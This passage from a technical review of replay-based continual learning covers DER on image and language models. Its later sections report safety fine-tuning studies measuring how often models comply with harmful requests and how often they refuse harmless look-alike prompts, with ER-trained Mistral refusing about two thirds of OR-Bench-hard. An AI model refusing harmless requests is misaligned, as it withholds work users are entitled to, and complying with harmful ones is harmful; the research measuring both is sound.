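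Critics object that GDumb isn't continual learning. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) rejects it as a valid strategy because the model never adapts and has to be retrained from scratch for each task. Verwimp and colleagues make the same point and add that nothing learned on one task can help with the next. They suggest that GDumb succeeds because training a new network can lead to a solution anywhere, while replay keeps a network in the first task's low-loss region, and the part of that region that also suits later tasks can only shrink.

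The objection is correct about GDumb as a method, but GDumb is still useful as a baseline. If a continual learner with the same buffer does no better than GDumb, training on the data it discarded gave it no measurable benefit. On one benchmark, *GDumb* reports a training time of 60 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for ordinary training on the stream, but this counts only a single training run. A system that had to make predictions after every task would need to repeat that run each time.

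A follow-up, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), replaced the features that a network learns from the stream with random functions of the raw pixels, and the random features did consistently better. This result suggests that the networks never learned good features, whereas GDumb attributes the weakness of single-pass methods to forgetting.

### Overfitting and temporary forgetting

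Verwimp and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for overfitting to the buffer. They made ten passes over each task to provoke overfitting, then finished the task with 10 or 20 training steps on the buffer alone. These steps were meant to move the weights away from the edge of the old task's low-loss region.

With 100 stored images, the extra steps raised accuracy on the five digit pairs from 72.9 to 82.3 percent. With 1,000 images the gain was only 1.6 points, as expected if small buffers caused the problem. On the first 25 classes of Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 25.7 to 29.8 percent with 100 images. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. More training on the buffer reduced overfitting to it in these experiments, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when they trained on ten stored digits alone.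 This is probably because 10 or 20 steps are enough to move away from the edge but too few to overfit to the buffer.

Verwimp and colleagues also explain why replay does not prevent forgetting when a new task begins. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a stored example and 0.01 for a new one, the cross-entropy gradients for the correct class's logit are −0.01 and −0.99, respectively. The new example therefore has about 99 times the influence, even though the batches are of equal size. Replay can counteract this only after the loss on the stored examples has risen.

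In the two-weight network with replay, the output for the old example rises from 1 to 1.14 over the first eight steps and then slowly returns to 1. Researchers call this temporary drop in performance on old data the stability gap. None of the tables above show it, because they report accuracy measured at the end of each task. The gap matters for a system that people keep using while it trains.

### Limited computation and abundant storage

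Most of these benchmarks limit how many images a method may store but not how long it may train, and training times vary widely. On CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours for DER and 300 hours for MER, which aligns gradients through many small steps. Gradient-based sample selection processed 0.73 images per second, compared with 3.71 for DER++.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) limits the amount of computation instead. A ResNet-50 already trained on 1.2 million images receives 60,000 more at each of 20 time steps, and each time step allows at most 400 training steps with batches of 1,500 images. This is enough for ten passes over the new images, or for one pass over half of the original 1.2 million. A second benchmark uses photographs of landmarks, with 29,000 new images and 100 training steps per time step. Methods that need more computation per training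 step get fewer steps. Under these limits, none of the sampling rules or distillation losses tested did better than replaying stored images drawn uniformly at random.

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, varied the amount of storage instead. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and stored 20 to 400 of the 500 training images per class. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five runs. WA is another method that corrects the bias towards new classes, and FOSTER temporarily enlarges the network for each task.

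| Method | 20 per class | 80 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| WA | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |

FOSTER leads plain replay by almost 18 points with 20 stored images per class, the usual amount in such benchmarks. With 200 or more, the lead is about 2 points, and FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train. The comparison does not include dark experience replay, but that method's lead over plain replay shrinks in a similar way on CIFAR-10.

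Accuracy on new tasks generally fell as the buffer grew and old images made up more of the training data. Cho and colleagues compared plain replay with a network retrained from scratch on the same stored and new images. Replay was more accurate when the buffer held up to 40 percent of the old data, with 71.6 percent against 70.0 at that size. Retraining was more accurate when the buffer held 80 percent, by 78.9 to 75.7.

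Their own method tries to restore plasticity without retraining from scratch. Partway through each task, it moves the weights that have received weak or inconsistent gradients halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the rest of training. The method reached 74.5 percent accuracy with 200 stored images per class and 77.7 percent with 400, using about as much computation as plain replay. With 20 per class it scored 52.2 percent, well below the methods designed for small buffers.

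### Pretrained vision models and a recent comparison

These networks were all trained from scratch or pretrained on similar images. Hickok and Kudithipudi came closer to current practice by fine-tuning OWL-ViT, an object detector, on 15 datasets. It had been trained on 6 billion image-text pairs and then on more than 700,000 images with marked objects. The replayed images came from the second set.

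In this experiment, the choice of stored images still mattered after broad pretraining. One buffer contained all those earlier images. The other left out images on which the model had a high loss but kept at least 50 of each class. The selective buffer raised the final score on LVIS, a test with a very broad range of objects, from 19.8 to 23.8, and on its rare objects from 15.5 to 20.0. Scores on the 15 new datasets also rose, from 31.6 to 33.2. All scores are mean average precision, a standard measure for object detection with a maximum of 100. The experiment didn't include dark experience replay.

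DER++ remains a common baseline. *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, from October 2026, compares it with four other methods. L2P and InfLoRA store no old images and adapt a large pretrained vision model by training a few added parameters. The paper's own method, Latent Concept PFN, trains once on handwritten letters or chest X-rays and then keeps its weights fixed. It learns a new class from a few labelled examples in its input. TabPFN, the pretrained classifier inside that method, is also a separate baseline, using the same stored examples and features from a fixed image network. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

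| Method | Rotated digits | Digit pairs, class-incremental | Tuberculosis in X-rays from four hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 91.8 | 74.9 | 77.7 |
| InfLoRA | 95.8 | 71.4 | 81.4 |
| L2P | 81.3 | 47.1 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN | 78.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Latent Concept PFN | 78.9 | 79.4 | 74.9 |

DER++ came second on all three tests, with very small buffers. On the digit pairs, it stored five images per digit, or 50 by the end. Its accuracy on earlier pairs dropped by an average of 27 points, compared with 7 points for Latent Concept PFN with the same 50 images. Six years after its introduction, DER++ is still competitive on problems of this size.

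### What the benchmarks assume

A typical benchmark limits storage to 20 images per class, about 4 percent of CIFAR-100, even though storage costs little. Cho and colleagues report that storing a terabyte costs under $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight A100 processors costs over $30 an hour. At that storage price, keeping the whole CIFAR-100 training set, about 150 megabytes, costs less than half a cent a month. A small buffer makes more sense where privacy rules prevent a developer from keeping the data.

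Image classification experiments typically have only 10 to 200 classes, so even a modest buffer can hold examples of each, and the logits for one image take up little space. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) tested many more classes by generating 500 tasks with ten new shapes each. ER had a buffer of 20,000 images and twice the computation of the other methods, but its accuracy still began to fall after a few dozen tasks. By the end, the buffer held only about four images per shape.

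In these experiments, the learner sees every earlier training example with its correct label and may store any of them. Even Hickok and Kudithipudi could draw on images from their model's earlier training. But someone who adapts a model that another organisation trained may have none of its training data.

In most of these tests, a class appears during one task and afterward returns only through the buffer. This makes forgetting as severe as possible and leaves the most for replay to recover. MNIST-360 is an exception because its digits return. Dziadzio and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training can overcome forgetting and accumulate knowledge when data recur over a long sequence. Replay has less to add if new data naturally contain much of the old.

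## Matching past outputs when the output is text

An image classifier produces one set of logits per image, while a language model produces one for every token of an answer. For dark experience replay, a stored example therefore consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and $n$ sets of logits $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each with a score for all $V$ entries in the vocabulary. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, average the squared distance over both tokens and vocabulary:

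$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(z_{t,v}-h_\theta(x,y_{<t})_v\big)^2\right].$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y_{<t})$ is the current model's logits after the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the stored answer. DER++ adds $\beta$ times the next-token loss on the same answer.

Summing over tokens gives a 300-token answer 100 times as many terms as a three-token one, while averaging gives every answer equal weight. Summing over the vocabulary matches the original DER loss, and averaging divides that sum by $V$, which is 128,256 for Llama 3.

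### The stored answer fixes the context

Each set of logits depends on the text before it. Suppose the stored answer to a question about Australia is "The capital is Canberra", but the current model would answer "Canberra". The stored logits for the fourth word are the old model's predictions after "The capital is". To get comparable logits, training has to run the current model on the stored answer rather than on its own. One forward pass then gives the logits at every position.

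Even small differences in context can make stored outputs less useful. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, stored the outputs of one language model, the teacher, to train smaller students. They packed several documents into each training sequence and at first shuffled the documents differently for the teacher and the student, so tokens after the first document had different text before them. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the student gained only 79 percent as much from the stored outputs as from a teacher running alongside it. Aligning the sequences removed this gap.

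The loss also acts only on contexts in the stored answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) point out in *InstructReplay* that it affects other contexts only through the shared weights. If the fine-tuned model begins its answers differently, it soon reaches text that no stored answer contains. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the current model instead writes a new answer to an old prompt, and a frozen copy of the model from the previous stage supplies the target outputs. Stored logits can't supply these targets, because the contexts don't exist until the current model writes them.

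It also matters who wrote the stored answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado take answers from a public dataset and record the base model's logits on them, while Shi and colleagues have the initial model write the answers itself. In the second case, matching token by token amounts to matching whole answers. Let $p$ be the old model's probabilities and $q$ the current model's. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so

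$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

*Forgetting in Language Models* adds that the ordinary next-token loss on such answers has the same expected value as the KL loss, up to a constant. With respect to the logits in a given context, the KL gradient is $q-p$, and the next-token gradient is $q$ minus a vector with 1 at the stored token and 0 elsewhere. If the old model sampled that token, the vector averages to $p$, so the two gradients are equal on average.

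Plain experience replay on a model's own answers is therefore a noisy form of output matching, and storing the logits removes the noise. When $q=p$, the KL gradient is zero, but the next-token gradient still has an expected squared length of $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, or about 0.49 for probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Storage and computation

The logits for 500 CIFAR-10 images take 20 KB, at 40 bytes per image. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the logits for one token take 256,512 bytes, at 2 bytes per score. A 300-token answer then needs about 77 MB, and 500 such answers need about 38 GB. The answers themselves take only 0.6 MB, at 4 bytes per token.

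A disk can easily hold 38 GB, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored the base model's logits for a buffer of 500 examples. Larger buffers are harder to store. Shi and colleagues replay 9,600 answers that average 312 to 363 tokens, depending on the model. With the same vocabulary, the logits for these answers would take 770 to 890 GB. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that the logits for a trillion tokens of pretraining text would take 128 petabytes, which works out to one byte per score.

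The table compares the alternatives for 500 answers of 300 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters.

| What to keep | Space | Old model's computation per replayed answer | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 38 GB | None | Exact |
| The 50 highest probabilities per token | 23 MB | None | Biased |
| About 12 sampled vocabulary entries per token | 5 MB | None | Correct on average |
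| Final hidden states | 1.2 GB | About 7% of a forward pass | Exact |
| A frozen copy of the model | 16 GB of memory, or almost none with LoRA | One forward pass | Exact |

The first four options also require one forward pass per answer to record the outputs. The original DER avoids this pass by recording logits during training, which isn't possible when the buffer is assembled afterwards.

**Keeping only the top scores.** Anshumann and colleagues store each vocabulary entry in 3 bytes, with 17 bits for its identity and 7 for its probability. The space is small, but discarding the rest distorts the target. Let $s$ be the total probability of the entries kept. The gradient of the truncated KL loss with respect to the current logit $h_i$ is

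$$s\,q_i-p_i \ \text{ for entries kept},\qquad s\,q_i \ \text{ for the rest.}$$

Suppose the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.3 over the rest of the vocabulary. If only the top two are kept, $s$ is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the current model gives them 0.71 and 0.29 and everything else zero. Training on this loss would therefore change even a model that had forgotten nothing. Truncation also works poorly with squared distance, because a rise in any of the omitted scores would not affect the distance.

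One fix adds a "ghost token" that stands for all the discarded entries. In the example, its target is 0.3. The top two tokens then get their correct gradients, but the loss does not determine how the 0.3 is divided among the discarded entries.

Anshumann and colleagues instead draw entries at random from the old distribution and store how often each one comes up. They use 50 draws per token, so an entry drawn ten times gets a target of 0.2. Each target is a rough estimate, but the estimates are correct on average. In their tests, storing about 12 distinct entries per token gave a gradient within 4 degrees of the full one, while storing the 50 most likely entries gave a gradient 48 degrees off. Training from the stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as running the teacher alongside the student, and about 10 percent slower than training without a teacher.

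**Storing hidden states.** A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed output matrix. With 4,096 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, the hidden states for 500 answers take up about 1.2 GB. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) store hidden states for 1,000 texts and recompute the logits during training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix has about 525 million weights, so the multiplication takes about 7 percent of the compute of a forward pass. If fine-tuning changes the matrix, the original must also be kept, which takes up about 1 GB.

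Hidden states can also serve as targets. Zhang and colleagues propose a loose version that classes each value as high or low if it lies more than one standard deviation above or below its mean, and as middling otherwise. The loss penalises a value only when it leaves its original range.

A frozen copy of the old model can also recompute its outputs whenever training replays an answer. Riemer and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the compute for a training step by 1.5, because it adds one forward pass to the usual forward and backward passes, which they count as equal. On the more common estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the factor is 1.33. Only replayed answers need the extra pass, so the overall increase is smaller if the batch also contains new data.

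A second copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB of memory at 2 bytes per weight. LoRA avoids the need for this copy because the original weights $W$ are still present, and switching off the addition $BA$ restores the old model. The saving is mainly in memory, although Riemer and colleagues suggest that LoRA also greatly reduces the compute needed for the second pass. The two versions' internal values differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so most of the pass has to run twice.

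Even that saving depends on keeping the additions separate from the weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merge each addition into the weights after its task, so switching off the newest one restores only the previous task's model. Their stored logits still give the original model's outputs.

### Why the choice of loss matters more

With a large vocabulary, the squared distance between the stored and current logits can penalise a uniform shift of all logits more than a serious error, even though the shift doesn't change the probabilities.

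Suppose the old model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, with everything else negligible. Fine-tuning then raises the logit for "Sydney" by 4.4, which swaps the two probabilities. The table compares this with a rise of 0.1 in every logit.

| Change in the logits | Squared distance, averaged over 128,256 entries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" rises by 4.4 | 0.00015 | 1.76 |
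| Every logit rises by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The penalty for the harmless uniform shift is about 66 times the penalty for the wrong answer. Summing over the vocabulary instead of averaging would multiply both penalties by 128,256 and leave the ratio the same. Subtracting the average logit from each set before comparing them would remove the penalty for the shift, but the penalty for the wrong answer would still be tiny.

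The gradients are just as uneven. For the logit of "Sydney", the KL gradient is 0.8. The gradient of the averaged squared distance would be about the same with ten classes (0.88), but with 128,256 entries it is 0.00007. A value of $\alpha$ that works for a small classifier could therefore be thousands of times too small for a language model.

In DER++, this leaves the label term almost unopposed. If $\alpha=\beta$ and each logit could move independently, the balance point described earlier for image classifiers would become

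$$h=z+\frac{V}{2}(y-q),$$

where $y$ is 1 at the stored token and 0 elsewhere. The factor $V/2$ rises from 5 for ten classes to 64,128. The label term could raise the stored token's logit by 10 before the two balanced, at which point the model would give that token a probability of 99.98 percent.

These are worst cases, because a language model's logits cannot move independently. All 128,256 depend on the same 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so a change that raises the score for "Sydney" will usually move many other scores too, which increases the squared distance. This may be why Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's averaged loss, with $\alpha=1$, still kept models close to their original behaviour.

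KL divergence avoids both problems, but its direction matters. The forward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, weights errors by the old model's probabilities, while the reverse direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights them by the current model's. Suppose the old model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

| Current probabilities | What changed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
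|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | A likely token almost disappeared | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | An unlikely token became common | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Forward KL penalises losing an old behaviour more heavily, while reverse KL penalises gaining a new one more heavily. Forward KL therefore seems the more natural choice for preventing forgetting, and Shi and colleagues use it. Riemer and colleagues write their penalty as reverse KL. The difference matters little while the model stays close to its starting point, because both directions reduce to the same quadratic penalty for small changes.

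Anshumann and colleagues compared these losses by training 300-million-parameter models from scratch with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The final next-token loss was 2.75 with forward KL, 3.37 with reverse KL and 5.38 with squared error, compared with 2.81 without a teacher. The ranking supports forward KL, but the gaps may be much smaller in replay, because a fine-tuned model starts with its teacher's outputs and only has to stay near them.

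### No original data and no list of old tasks

Riemer and colleagues point out that open language models almost never come with their training data, partly because of licensing, privacy and the value of paid annotations. Reservoir sampling then has nothing to sample from, so developers have to find or generate substitute text.

The outputs from earlier stages of training are usually missing too, so only the finished model can supply targets. In this respect, the method is closer to function distance regularisation than to the original DER.

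A language model also has no list of old tasks from which to draw a balanced buffer. Zhang and colleagues use random pretraining text. Shi and colleagues use equal numbers of prompts for instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who want to preserve safety, use 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. Each choice protects different behaviour, and an ability missing from the buffer has only indirect protection.

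A broadly trained model's outputs are usually sensible from the start, so the buffer contains fewer of the poor early targets that DER can store for a new class. But matching the old outputs also preserves the model's faults. Before any fine-tuning, one of the models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested complied with 52.1 percent of harmful requests, and another refused 72.4 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

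DER's advantage in image classification comes partly from reducing bias towards new classes. This benefit may also be missing for language models, because their vocabulary normally stays the same during fine-tuning. A similar bias could still arise if, for example, training on short answers raised the end-of-answer token's score in every context. Matching stored logits from longer answers would counteract this, but so would ordinary replay of those answers.

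## Direct tests of dark experience replay on language models

A language model that only classifies text has few logits to store, much like an image classifier. M'hamdi, Ren and May (2022) ran an early test of logit replay on such a model in *Cross-lingual Continual Learning*. They trained multilingual BERT on six languages in turn to recognise which of 117 intents a request expresses. They compared plain experience replay with two versions that also penalise the squared distance between the current model and the model from the previous language, measured on either logits or internal representations. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and final accuracy in percent, with training starting from either the language with the most training data or the one with the least.

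| Method | Forgetting, most data first | Forgetting, least data first | Accuracy, most data first | Accuracy, least data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.5 | 5.5 | 92.1 | 88.8 |
| ER | 0.7 | 2.4 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| ER with logit matching | 1.4 | 4.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| ER with representation matching | 1.5 | 4.0 | 91.6 | 90.2 |

Matching past outputs made ER worse. One likely reason is that the teacher is the previous model, which by the fifth language has already forgotten some of the first. Matching it pulls the network towards partly forgotten outputs, while the stored labels are still correct. The intents are also the same in every language, so logit matching has no bias towards new classes to reduce.

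### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

The main tests of DER on models that generate answers concern safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusing harmful requests as the old task. The setting is a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company first trains LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. A customer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify, or 10,000 programming tasks. DER stores safety examples equal in number to 5 percent of the customer's data, along with the safety-trained model's logits for them.

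After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model complied with 66.0 percent of harmful requests without protection and 0.5 percent with DER. It scored 22.0 percent on mathematics with DER and 24.8 percent without it, a difference of 14 problems out of 500 that could be due to chance.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with, averaged over three test sets. In the last three columns, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

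| Method | Mathematics | Reviews | Code | Mathematics, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
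| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

With harmless customer data, A-GEM did about as well as DER on safety and slightly better on all three new tasks. This is surprising because A-GEM barely improved on training with no protection in the image experiments. It may do better here because the safety-trained model already refuses harmful requests, so preventing damage is enough. Harmful customer data are harder for A-GEM because their gradients directly oppose those of the stored refusals. EWC did badly on both safety and the new tasks. It left harmful compliance at 44.8 percent after training on mathematics and cut the programming score from 20.7 to 8.5 percent.

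Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples. This version keeps the model's final hidden states on the customer's data close to those of the safety-trained model. The method's compliance rates in the table are identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying error. When Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful share of the mathematics data to 20 percent, Learning without Forgetting's compliance rate rose to 55.6 percent, while DER's was 3.5 percent. At a 30 percent share, the rates were 59.9 and 4.8 percent.

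None of these methods is plain ER, but the closest is SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples and their refusals into the customer's data. It complied with harmful requests more often than DER did, by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and scored the same or slightly higher on the new tasks. Refresh Learning, another method in the study, also replays labels but adds an unlearning step before each update. With harmless customer data, it complied with at most 0.2 percent of harmful requests but lost 8 points of accuracy on the reviews. These results show that replaying safety data works, but they give little reason to prefer logits to labels.

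DER needed few stored examples. With 10 percent harmful data in the mathematics set, cutting the buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. Lisa, another defence that trains on safety data, did slightly better than DER on two of the three tasks with 10 percent harmful data, but its harmful compliance rose further at higher shares, reaching 7.1 percent when 30 percent of the data was harmful.

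With DER, the model also refused more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After training on the mathematics data with 10 percent harmful examples, it refused 14.4 percent of them, compared with 1.3 percent without protection. The study does not report this rate for the safety-trained model before it was trained on the customer's data, so DER may have added refusals or preserved existing ones. The study also does not report the rate for SafeInstr.

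### Labels and logits tested separately

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the missing comparison between ER and DER. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first on code completion, then on German-language summarisation, then on science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. Each pass over the new data also included all 500 stored safety examples, so replay made up 9 percent of the training examples. They kept the buffer fixed and switched ER's label loss and DER's logit loss on and off separately. Using both losses gives DER++.

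The table gives percentages after the third task, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-hard and XSTest are sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard refused | Mistral: XSTest refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: OR-Bench-hard refused | Llama: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
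| No protection | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| ER | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

ER almost eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral, but the model refused about two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. DER changed both models' behavior only slightly, so Mistral still answered 46.7 percent of harmful requests.

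ER trains the model to give the answers in the buffer, while DER trains it to keep the predictions it made before fine-tuning. As in image classification, ER's label loss keeps raising the score of a stored answer even when the model already gives it. When the stored answer is a refusal, this also makes the model more likely to refuse other requests, because the same weights produce all its responses.

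Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the buffer contained no examples of the model's faults. DER preserved the faults anyway, because nothing in its loss pushes the model to change its behavior on other requests.

The same reasoning explains why DER looks so much better in Alssum and colleagues' study, where the teacher had just learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on mathematics with DER, Mistral-7B complied with 7.1 percent of harmful requests in their study and 46.7 percent in the factorial study. The two studies also used different test requests and judge models, but the factorial study's teacher answered half of all harmful requests, and such a teacher can hardly produce a student that refuses nearly all of them.

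The composition of the buffer may exaggerate how much ER increases refusals of harmless requests. The buffer's harmful requests are direct, while its harmless ones were written to resemble attempts to trick a model. A model could learn to handle both by refusing direct requests on sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. It would then refuse many of the harmless test requests, which are mostly direct. Refusals also make up 70 percent of the buffer. In two task orders, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced DER++'s refusals on OR-Bench-hard, from 58.8 to 48.0 percent in one and from 64.6 to 50.0 percent in the other. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.3 to 13.8 percent and from 6.7 to 7.9 percent, respectively.

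### Combining the two losses

On Mistral, DER++ was much closer to ER than to DER. Adding labels lowered harmful compliance by 68.6 points when training did not include a logit loss and by 39.6 points when it did. On Llama, the reductions were 37.1 and 3.5 points, but harmful compliance was only 4.9 percent with DER alone, which left little to reduce.

DER++'s clearest benefit was on XSTest, where its refusal rate on harmless requests was 10.7 percentage points lower than ER's on Mistral and 14.4 points lower on Llama. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave both losses a weight of 1 and tested no other weights. Since the logit loss averages over the whole vocabulary, a larger weight on it might bring DER++ closer to the original model.

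The pattern held in several checks. With DER++, both models ended below their original rates of harmful compliance in all six possible task orders. Over three random seeds with one task order, Mistral complied with 45.4 percent of harmful requests under DER and 1.1 percent under ER. Replay training takes more update steps than ordinary fine-tuning, but a control with the extra steps but no replay loss changed the averages by at most 3.3 points.

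A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 2.1 percent of harmful requests and refused 79.0 percent of OR-Bench-hard prompts. After fine-tuning with ER, it answered 1.2 percent and refused 91.6 percent. With DER, it answered 2.1 percent and refused 82.4 percent.

Replay had little effect on the three new tasks. Mistral's average code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every condition, up from 9.8 before fine-tuning. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was at most 2.3 points without protection and at most 1.2 with replay. Because the buffer held no examples of these tasks and little was forgotten even without protection, the results concern the retention of safety behaviour and do not show whether logits or labels better protect a newly learned skill.

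Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how training changed each model's refusal direction, which they defined as the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. On Mistral, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after the three tasks was 0.98 with DER, 0.72 with ER and 0.74 with no protection. ER therefore changed the direction about as much as unprotected training did, although the two had opposite effects on harmful compliance.

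On Llama, removing the direction from the model's activations eliminated 69 percent of refusals before fine-tuning and 71 percent after DER, but only 6 percent after ER. DER preserved the original mechanism as well as the behaviour. After ER, the model's refusals must depend largely on something else, perhaps another direction or another layer.

### Matching hidden states or attention

In the safety studies, the stored examples show the behaviour that training should preserve. In GeRe, Zhang and colleagues instead replayed 1,000 general texts while training Llama-3.1-8B on 15 classification and question-answering tasks in turn. They compared ordinary replay of the texts with versions that also matched the original model's logits or final hidden states. Those versions all kept the next-token loss on the texts, so they resemble DER++ more than DER.

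The table gives final scores in percent, averaged over three runs. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and the original model scored 66.5 percent on it. Joint training on the 15 tasks averaged 81.0 percent accuracy with full fine-tuning and 80.3 percent with LoRA.

| Replay on general text | MMLU, full fine-tuning | 15 tasks, full fine-tuning | MMLU, LoRA | 15 tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
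| None | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| Next-token loss | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| With KL divergence on outputs | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| With squared distance on hidden states | 55.0 | 67.5 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| With loose ranges for hidden states | 55.4 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

In full fine-tuning, matching hidden states raised accuracy on the 15 tasks by about 28 points over ordinary replay, even though the buffer held no examples of those tasks. Matching outputs by KL divergence raised it by less than 3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a few large values dominate the softmax probabilities, while hidden states retain finer detail.

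That explanation also bears on DER, which matches logits before the softmax. Let $U$ be the output matrix, $h$ the current hidden state and $h_0$ the stored one. If $U$ doesn't change, the squared distance between the logits is

$$\lVert Uh-Uh_0\rVert^2=(h-h_0)^\top U^\top U\,(h-h_0).$$

DER's loss is then a squared distance between hidden states that gives more weight to directions that affect the logits more. In this respect it is closer to hidden-state matching than to KL divergence. However, GeRe did not test DER's loss, and full fine-tuning also changes $U$.

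The comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhang and colleagues tried three weights for the hidden-state losses and only one for the KL loss. With the best weights, squared distance reached 60.7 percent on MMLU and 72.6 on the tasks, and the loose ranges reached 60.8 and 74.5. The KL result was also unstable. Accuracy on the tasks with the KL loss fell from 42.0 to 35.5 percent when they placed exactly four replayed texts in every batch of 64 instead of mixing them in at random.

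Some of the lost accuracy was also temporary. Average accuracy dropped sharply after a task whose instructions didn't list the possible answers, mainly because the model did worse on two similar tasks. It recovered on both after training on later tasks with the usual format. Hidden-state matching may therefore have helped partly by preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. With LoRA, where forgetting was milder, the choice of loss barely affected task accuracy, and hidden-state matching mainly helped on MMLU.

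*SEEKR* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. According to *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025), the method selects attention heads by how prone they are to forgetting and how sensitive they are to the task, then distils those heads on stored examples. This reduces the amount of replay needed, but fine-tuning the whole model can still take a lot of computation.

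*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* compared these targets on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using text the model generated. After three domains, adding hidden-state matching to output matching raised the average score by 0.63 points, while SEEKR's attention loss lowered it by 0.06, which was within the noise. After five domains, hidden-state matching added about one point when each old domain received little replay. With more replay, a combination of hidden-state, attention and related losses made no measurable difference. The large advantage of hidden states in GeRe may therefore depend on full fine-tuning or on a small amount of replay.

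### Distilling towards the end of each task

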